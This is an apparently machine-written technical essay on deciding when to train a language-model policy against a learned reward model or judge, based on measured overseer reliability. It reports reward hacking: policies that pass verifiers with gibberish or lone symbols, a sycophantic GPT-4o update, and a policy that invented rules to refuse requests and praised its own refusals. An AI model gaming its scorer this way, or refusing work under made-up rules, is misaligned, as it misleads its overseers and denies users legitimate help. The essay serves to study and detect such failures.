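# Gating policy optimization on the measured reliability of a learned overseer model

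## How a policy comes to exploit the model that scores it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model writes an answer, a scorer rates it, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. A plain program can score some kinds of work, as unit tests do for code. No such program can check whether a summary is faithful or advice is sound, so developers usually train a second model to score answers by imitating human judgment. The model in training is the *policy*. The *overseer* is any learned model whose scores serve as the policy's reward, such as a reward model fitted to people's preferences or a language model instructed to act as a judge.

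Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever outputs the overseer scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. How much damage this does depends partly on timing. Developers may train the policy against an overseer that is not yet reliable, or keep training after the policy has changed so much that a once-reliable overseer misjudges its outputs. A training schedule sets when the policy and the overseer each train. Its strictest element is a *gate*, a rule that lets policy updates start, continue or resume only while some measure of the overseer's reliability meets a set condition.

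### The training loop

At each step, the policy samples one or more outputs for every prompt in a batch, the overseer scores them, and the training algorithm updates the policy's weights to make outputs that scored better than expected more likely. The updated policy then generates the outputs for the next batch. The overseer's score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that developers want the score to track. Researchers estimate the true reward with a *reference judge*, a source of scores that they trust more than the overseer and never use as the reward. The reference judge may be people, an answer key or a stronger model.

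Much later work follows the recipe of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI showed labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and released about 64,800 such comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns choices like these into a scoring function. It gives each output y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y), and makes the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₀ depend only on the difference:

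P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score difference of zero means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring output, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P over the choices people made. A reward model that has learned nothing gives every pair even odds and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Because only differences enter the formula, the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The comparisons constrain the scores only for the kinds of output that people compared, and the reward model extrapolates to all others.

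That is one reason for the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues did not reward the policy with r alone but with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log term is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave the penalty two jobs: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applies the same penalty token by token.

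Most of the policy updates in the work that follows use PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), both described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). PPO clips its objective to discourage large changes in a single update, and it compares the reward with a separate network's prediction, called the value function. GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both algorithms take the overseer's scores as given, so under GRPO an undeserved extra point raises an output relative to the rest of its group as much as a deserved one would.

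### Overoptimization

A policy *exploits* its overseer when it gains proxy reward through the overseer's errors rather than through better outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so the policy could easily raise its reward by apologizing. Exploitation also affected a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The updated model endorsed nearly anything users told it. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the main rewards, while offline benchmarks looked good.

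*Overoptimization* occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. It resembles overfitting, but Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the overseer even on new prompts, but those higher scores no longer reflect better quality. Checking the proxy reward on held-out prompts will therefore not reveal the problem.

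Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training a range of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and having labelers compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, until people liked the summaries with higher scores less. The most heavily optimized policy wrote long, garbled summaries containing phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp".

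Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took the people out. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for them, and its score counted as the true reward by definition. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of policy outputs. The team trained much smaller proxy reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained policies with PPO against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, flattened and then fell, later and more gently for larger proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning fitted

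R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants for a given setup (the paper has α and β, unrelated to the penalty coefficient above). R is zero for the starting policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. At d = 1 the logarithm vanishes and the gain is simply a, while b sets how fast the overseer's errors eat into further gains. The derivative, a − b − b log d, is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is the peak. The gain is gone at d = e^(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5 the curve runs like this:

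| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | True reward R(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Beyond 55 nats this policy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning began, but the proxy score keeps rising and doesn't show when the decline started. If b falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and occurs at 20 nats. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so a policy trained against a better overseer can go further and gain more. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

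In these runs, the gold score at a given KL distance was the same whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Lambert instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. The first result is the one Gao and colleagues measured, though they warn that other hyperparameters might change it.

The proposed explanation for the decline is that the policy's outputs drift out of the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

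These results come from a 2022 paper on models of the GPT-3 generation, and the constants are specific to that setup. By the paper's own account, the formula may also fail very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same shape fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The 2022 paper did not determine how the safe distance depends on the amount of data behind the overseer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K passes log M, more distance adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Extending the safe distance takes far more data, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000,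 the range tested, only about doubles log M. The paper tests the dependence on M by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, so whether it carries over to policies in training is still open.

### Immature and stale overseers

An *immature overseer* is not yet accurate enough on the policy's outputs when policy training starts. Gao and colleagues produced several of these when they varied the amount of training data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. At 2,000 the validation loss was 0.686, against 0.693 for a coin flip, and 8,000 comparisons brought it down to 0.655. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score at all, so the shortage was of labels and not of training steps. Optimizing against the near-chance models gained very little true reward. (For these gold scores the team used best-of-n sampling,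 which draws n outputs and keeps the one the overseer scores highest, and not reinforcement learning.)

An overseer can also be reliable enough for some prompts but not for others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so it excluded them. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts in this training stage lowered the score on AIME25, a competition mathematics benchmark, by 2%.

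A *stale overseer* was accurate on an earlier policy's outputs and is less accurate on the current policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the policy's outputs are points in a square and the reward model is a tiny network fitted to points from the starting policy. At first the reward model ranks pairs of the policy's points correctly, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes. The true reward improves for a while and then worsens.

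Their evidence from language models is less direct. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, they refitted the reward model to the old labels, giving more weight to outputs that the current policy was more likely to produce. The win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. But they also changed the KL penalty at the same time, measuring it from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one, and an ablation with a single random seed suggests that this change produced about two thirds of such a gain. Correcting the reward model's staleness probably accounts for some of the rest.

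More labels of the same kind will fix immaturity but generally not staleness. Ackermann and colleagues show that when a reward model cannot represent human judgment exactly, the approximation that fits best on the starting policy's outputs is usually not the one that fits best on a later policy's. Even unlimited labels on the old outputs would not remove the resulting error. For the same reason, a test on held-out pairs from the start of the run can detect an immature overseer but can miss a stale one. Detecting staleness requires measuring *on-policy accuracy*, the overseer's agreement with the reference judge on fresh outputs of the current policy.

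A judge does not always go stale, at least not quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on rewards from a language-model judge and also graded all 25,600 samples against an answer key. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. However, the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so more than half of the data put almost no optimization pressure on the judge.

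### What a schedule decides

A schedule can start updating the policy at once or after a *warm-up*, a period in which only the overseer trains. While the policy trains, developers can *freeze* the overseer's weights or *co-train* the two models by alternating small updates within one run. They can also *refresh* the overseer between rounds by retraining it on labels for the latest policy's outputs, in which case they must choose how often to do so. The schedule must also set when the policy stops training, which can be after a set number of steps, at a KL limit or after a failed reliability check.

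These choices constrain one another. A warm-up addresses an immature overseer but not a stale one. If the overseer is frozen, protection against staleness depends mostly on the halting rule. If it is refreshed, the interval between refreshes determines how far the policy moves along the Gao curve, and too long an interval lets the policy pass the peak before the next refresh.

PPO's value function has warm-up schedules too, which are easy to confuse with the overseer's. The value function, or critic, predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given point in an output. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) recommends training the critic to convergence under a fixed policy, because a badly initialized critic biases the policy toward short answers. One experiment in *EVPO* (2026) trains the critic alone for 200 steps before updating the policy. For the agent in *T1*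 (2026), the critic's explained variance (the share of the variation in returns that it accounts for, where 1 is perfect) started at −33.6 without a warm-up and settled between 0.71 and 0.86 with one. But the critic learns to predict the overseer's scores whether or not they are right, so it could predict them perfectly even while the policy exploits the overseer.

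## Measuring the overseer on the current policy's outputs

Developers usually measure an overseer's accuracy, which is how often it puts two outputs in the same order as the reference judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as an average over some distribution of output pairs, so it depends heavily on which distribution is chosen. A benchmark's prompts and outputs were collected once, often from other models, so an overseer's accuracy on it can differ a lot from its accuracy on the current policy's outputs.

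### Why a fixed benchmark misleads

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies against many reward models in a simulated setting. They found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces an accuracy benchmark of a widely used kind, likewise calls a high score necessary but not sufficient for good training.

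In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark ranking of judges was partly reversed. The team trained judges of different sizes to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that served as the reference judge. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect), then trained policies against the judges.

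| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test set | Reference judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given grading rubrics | 89.7 | Exploitation |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Exploitation |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Exploitation |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |

Of these four judges, only the one with the lowest agreement yielded policies whose scores from the reference judge kept rising. Those rising scores did not reflect real improvement, because the policies had learned to produce outputs that the reference judge also overrated.

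Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, followed several overseers through whole training runs. These overseers, called verifiers, checked whether the policy's answers to math problems matched known reference answers. Programs with hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject right answers in unfamiliar formats. On the Skywork-OR1 dataset, the best such programs recognized only 78% of the right answers. The team therefore applied the rules first and used a language model to check only the answers that the rules rejected.

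They tried a small off-the-shelf model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in this role, and also a version they had fine-tuned for verification. The fine-tuned version did better on a fixed test, where precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of right answers accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 sampled training questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers as the reference judge. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's for about 450 iterations. It then surged, while GPT-4o's reward fell steeply toward the end of the run and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.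 With the off-the-shelf verifier, the training reward did not diverge from GPT-4o's in this way. The best policy trained with that verifier averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0% for the rules alone.

Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of junk answer on 471 problems. The last three columns below give the share of each kind that the verifier accepted as correct.

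| Verifier | Precision / recall on the fixed test | Misleading opening phrase | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B | 0.68 / 0.49 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The last two verifiers have the same precision, but one of them accepts junk far more often. xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other three write out their reasoning first. The paper suggests that this reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. In a training run with xVerify, the gap between its reward and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004.

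The off-the-shelf verifier accepted a lot of junk in the direct test, but the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. The proposed explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter policy was too weak to find the flaws. If so, a training run without exploitation doesn't show that the overseer is safe to use with a stronger policy.

### Why low average error is no guarantee

An overseer's average error on its training data does limit how badly it can misjudge a policy, but the limit loosens as the policy moves. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound of this kind. Let r be the overseer's score and r\* the true reward, both between 0 and 1. Let D₀ be the distribution of prompts and outputs behind the overseer's training data, and D the distribution that the current policy produces. If L is the overseer's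 mean squared error on D₀, then

|average of r on D − average of r\* on D| ≤ C√L, where C = √(1 + χ²(D‖D₀))

The χ² divergence is the average over D₀ of (D/D₀)², minus 1. C is therefore 1 when the policy's outputs match the training distribution, and it grows as the policy favors outputs that were rare there. The theorem requires C and L to be finite, and D to give zero probability to outputs that are impossible under D₀. L is the error against the true reward, which preference labels do not directly measure.

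Suppose, for example, that one output in 1,000 under D₀ is junk that the overseer scores 1 although it is worth 0, and that every other score is correct. L is then 0.001. If the policy learns to produce junk half the time, C is about 15.8 and the bound is 0.5, which equals the amount by which the overseer now overstates the policy's quality. If the policy produces only junk, the overstatement is 1, the whole range of the reward. Reaching that point requires a KL divergence from D₀ of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A test set of 1,000 random outputs from D₀ has a 37% chance of containing no junk.

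A KL penalty helps only if it is strong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes a policy that exactly maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence. The true reward this policy loses by training on the proxy depends on exp((r − r\*)/β), so halving β squares that factor. The paper also bounds the loss by the overseer's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs, multiplied by the standard deviation of the true reward and a constant. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant can be as large as e^(2/β)/β, which is 7.4 at β = 1, 109 at β = 0.5 and about 4.9 billion at β = 0.1. Real runs need not come near the worst case, but when the penalty is weak, a small average error on the starting policy's outputs cannot rule it out.

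Errors that average out can also make an overseer unreliable for selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes an overseer whose errors average zero at every level of true quality, but are large for middling outputs and absent for all others. As selection gets stricter, the selected outputs become mostly middling ones that the overseer overrated, so true quality eventually stops improving.

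### What each on-policy measure misses

Accuracy can mislead even when it is measured on the current policy's outputs, because it depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the policy gets 90% of its answers right, an overseer that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90%. The true positive rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and the false positive rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts, avoid this problem. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect overseer and 0 for one that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random. J gives equal weight to the false positive and false negative rates, but a policy can exploit only false positives.

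The training runs in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also provide figures for several other measures. Each run has 25,600 graded answers. The judge has 27 billion parameters and reports the probability that an answer is correct. Its developers calibrated it on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then froze it. For comparison, they ran a second judge on the same underlying model and read the probability from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

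| Measure on the policy's own answers | Calibrated judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Only right answer in a group of eight ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the overseer scores a random right output above a random wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing. It pools outputs from different prompts, so an overseer can do well partly by scoring all answers to easy questions higher. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. When exactly one of those answers was right, the calibrated judge picked it out just 59.3% of the time. Rare errors also barely lower AUROC. If 1% of wrong outputs outscore every right one and the ranking is otherwise perfect, AUROC is 0.99, and the policy can raise its reward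 by producing more outputs like that 1%.

The expected calibration error groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and the share of its answers that are right. A judge that gives every answer the same score, equal to the policy's overall accuracy, has a calibration error of zero but gives the policy no signal to learn from. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalizes such a judge.

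The gap between proxy and true reward is the most direct sign of exploitation if both are on the same scale. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary, only the change in the gap since the start of training is meaningful. A constant gap can be harmless because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any amount the overseer adds equally to all answers to a prompt. But the gap can also stay flat while false positives increase, if false negatives increase with them.

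The calibrated judge's gap stayed flat even though the policy's answers to test questions grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average. The growth probably reflected learning rather than the policy exploiting a preference for length in the judge, because a policy trained on the answer key itself reached 1,049 tokens.

The result comes from one random seed, on mathematics only, with a judge far larger than the policy. It also covers only 100 steps. The fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues tested did not diverge until about iteration 450, so it would have passed the same check at iteration 100.

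The same judge did worse in a second experiment that changed only the prompts. The policy trained on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed at the start. The judge had been slightly too strict before, but here it was too generous, with an average probability of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. At a cutoff of 0.5 it accepted 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.55. Its accuracy works out to about 86%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 83%. The share of wrong answers accepted did not grow during training, so the problem was poor calibration on hard problems rather than the policy learning to exploit the judge.

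### Measures that need no labels

Labels are costly, so developers sometimes train several overseers and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors this can detect. Take J overseers whose errors all have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, and suppose any fixed bias on a given prompt is common to all of them. Then

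error variance of the ensemble's average = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With four overseers, σ² = 1 and independent errors, the average has an error variance of 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.75. If the correlation between errors rises to 0.9, the overseers agree much more, with disagreement falling to 0.08, but their average is much less reliable, with an error variance of 0.93.

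If every overseer overrates an output by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the output really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab therefore conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions. In their tests of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Ensembles still help against errors that their members do not share. In simulated training, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used either the ensemble's lowest score or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement as the reward. Both methods reduced overoptimization under PPO, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined five exploits that ensembles failed to stop because every member scored them as improvements. In one case, the policy trained with the ensemble doubled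 the length of its outputs.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a different measure that needs no labels. They record where the starting policy's responses lie in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model, then measure the share of the current policy's responses that are outliers from that distribution at the 1% level. In their experiments, responses that exploited the reward model appeared as outliers. But a response can also be an outlier because it is better, so when the share rises, labels are still needed to distinguish exploitation from improvement.

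### How many labels a check needs

A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the overseer's on-policy accuracy. If the overseer agrees with the reference judge on 95 of 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%, or from one error in nine outputs to one in 45. This interval uses Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 100%.

Detecting a decline is harder, because both checks are uncertain. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of labels needed in each check is

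n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the two terms in the brackets are 0.917 and 0.392, and n comes to about 690.

| Fall in on-policy accuracy | Labels in each of two checks |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 690 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,840 |

Ten checks that can each detect a five-point fall would take 6,900 labels in total. Checking against a fixed requirement of 90% instead takes fewer labels, about 320 per check to detect a five-point shortfall. Both figures are for labels that each come from a different prompt. Tang and colleagues show that sampling more outputs per prompt does not reduce the uncertainty from having few prompts, so it is better to label one answer to each of 1,000 prompts than eight answers to each of 125.

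Measuring the gap between proxy and true reward takes even fewer outputs if the overseer and the reference judge score the same ones. Suppose the overseer wrongly accepts 3% of all outputs and wrongly rejects 2%, so the gap is one percentage point. With 1,000 shared outputs, the margin of error is about 1.4 points. If each scores a separate sample of 1,000 and the average reward is near one half, the margin is about 4.4 points.

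### Labeling the highest-scored outputs

A random sample is an inefficient way to find exploitation, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how strongly. They rank the starting policy's outputs by proxy reward from u = 0 to u = 1 and assume that outputs with the same true quality get the same score. After training with a KL penalty β, each rank counts toward the policy's average true reward in proportion to e^(u/β). From their formulas one can work out how much of the total weight falls on the top tenth:

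| Penalty β | KL divergence (nats) | Weight on the highest-scored tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | over 99.9% |

An overseer that ranks the top outputs backwards can appear reliable early in training and ruin the policy later. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues calculated that an overseer that ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest still brings the policy close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

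It makes sense, then, to label two samples at each check, a random one to estimate the rates for all outputs and one from the highest-scored outputs to find exploits. If 2% of outputs are exploits and all of them score in the top tenth, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, while 100 outputs from the top tenth will contain about 20. The two samples should stay separate because accuracy among the top outputs is not an estimate of overall accuracy. If the overseer only accepts or rejects, the second sample can come from the outputs it accepted.

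### When the reference judge shares the overseer's errors

All of these checks assume that the reference judge is right when the overseer is wrong. That assumption failed in the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues. The policies trained against reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their scores from the reference judge rose sharply. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a policy that forbade it, mark the response as finished and add a note praising the refusal. The researchers read more than 100 outputs and found this pattern in all of them. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not help.

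Using a different reference judge also helped little. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Comparing the training judge with either of these references would not have revealed a problem.

Part of the cause may be that the judges used to train these policies had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, and so perhaps its weaknesses. Policies trained against judges without that imitation exploited their own judge but didn't get high scores from the reference judge. This suggests choosing a reference judge that had no part in training the overseer, although the GPT-4.1 result shows that even a judge with a separate origin can share the overseer's errors.

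Afrin and Shihab recommend using two references that work by different mechanisms, such as an answer key and a learned judge. If the references' errors are independent, a reference's random errors can be separated from errors that all the overseers share, which is impossible with only one reference. But independence is hard to verify. Two learned references from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to disagree about which answers were better. An attempt to turn the two-reference method into a formal guarantee with 80 prompts produced bounds too wide to be informative, and narrowing them would have taken about 100,000 pairs of outputs.

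People can also check the reference judge. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on 1,000 answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But those answers came from ordinary models, not from a policy that was exploiting its verifier. GPT-4o did reject the symbols and gibberish that appeared later. To catch subtler exploits, people would need to grade some of the current policy's highest-scored outputs themselves, including those on which the overseer and the reference judge agree.

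## How reliable the overseer must be before the policy trains on it

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for GRPO training with an overseer that only accepts or rejects answers. Training lowers the share of wrong answers when the overseer's Youden's J is above zero and raises it when J is below zero. This result holds only while the overseer's error rates stay the same, and they change when the policy exploits the overseer.

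### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the policy answers a given prompt wrongly with probability w. If TPR and FPR are the overseer's true and false positive rates, and an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the average reward is

m = (1 − w) × TPR + w × FPR = TPR − Jw

The standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)). After GRPO's normalization, right answers average Jw/s and wrong answers average −J(1 − w)/s, a gap of J/s. The update moves the log odds of a wrong answer by this gap times w(1 − w), which is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Converting log odds back into a probability brings in the same factor again. With learning rate η, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

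dw/dt = −η (J/s) w²(1 − w)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. At J = 0, the policy drifts at random. At w = 1, nothing changes, regardless of J, because GRPO cannot reinforce right answers that the policy never produces.

A low but positive J slows training to J√(w(1 − w))/s times the speed with a perfect overseer. For example, an overseer that accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. It trains the policy at half speed when w is 0.5 and at about a third of full speed when w is 0.1. With a KL penalty, the threshold is still J = 0, but the outcome on either side is less extreme. The share of wrong answers settles below its starting level if J is positive and above it if J is negative.

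Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts to produce chosen error rates and averaged five runs per setting. Before this training, the policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
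| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The outcome changes at J = 0, as predicted, and false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The theory also implies that all runs with a positive J eventually perform equally well, but these runs lasted 1,410 steps, which was too short to test that. Over those steps, training with a J of 0.3 produced less than half of the gain from perfect rewards.

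### The assumption of fixed error rates

The derivation assumes small updates, group averages that match the true averages, and the same chance of acceptance for every wrong answer to a prompt. It also gives the direction only for the current value of J, so a gate that checks J once and then stays open relies on J not changing. J stays constant when the overseer's errors are random flips, because these don't depend on an answer's content. A learned overseer's errors do depend on content, so J can change as the policy learns to produce the wrong answers that pass.

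Even random errors affect some policies far more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, including experiments in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a share of the training questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions (an average J of 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% (an average J of 0.4).

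### A rare error that earns more than a right answer

An overseer might accept 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of one rare kind of wrong answer, the exploit. If exploits make up 1% of wrong answers, the false positive rate is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 95%, or about 10.9%, and J is about 0.79, higher than in any of the noisy settings in the coding experiment. But the average reward is still higher for an exploit (0.95) than for a right answer (0.90).

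To see where this can lead, take a hard prompt that the policy gets right 5% of the time. In the version of Rad and colleagues' model that limits each step with a KL term, an amount of training t multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(t × its average reward), and rescaling then makes the shares add up to 1. (The unit of t absorbs the learning rate and s. The result is also the best possible policy under a KL penalty of β = 1/t.)

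| Training t | Right | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Proxy reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8.7 | 76% | 1% | 22% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20 | 66% | 0% | 34% | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.93 | −0.05 |

J reaches zero only when exploits make up 94% of wrong answers, since (0.90 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.94. A gate that requires a positive J therefore lets training start too early, when an exploit already earns more reward than a right answer, and stops it too late, after exploits have grown from 1% to 22% of the policy's outputs. The sign of J correctly indicates whether accuracy is rising or falling at each moment, and accuracy peaks where J crosses zero, as the formula requires. But nobody could predict the later fall from J's early values, which are well above zero. The same J can also correspond to different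 shares of exploits on different prompts. If the policy starts out right half the time, exploits are still under 2% of its outputs when J reaches zero.

A rare exploit may spread more slowly than the table shows. In the model of GRPO without a KL term, the log odds of an answer also grow in proportion to how often the policy already gives it, so right answers can outgrow a rare exploit for a long time. Both versions treat the kinds of answer as separate, but in a neural network they share weights. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how this sharing can make the exploit spread faster. If the weight change that favors right answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over right answers, learning the task spreads the exploit.

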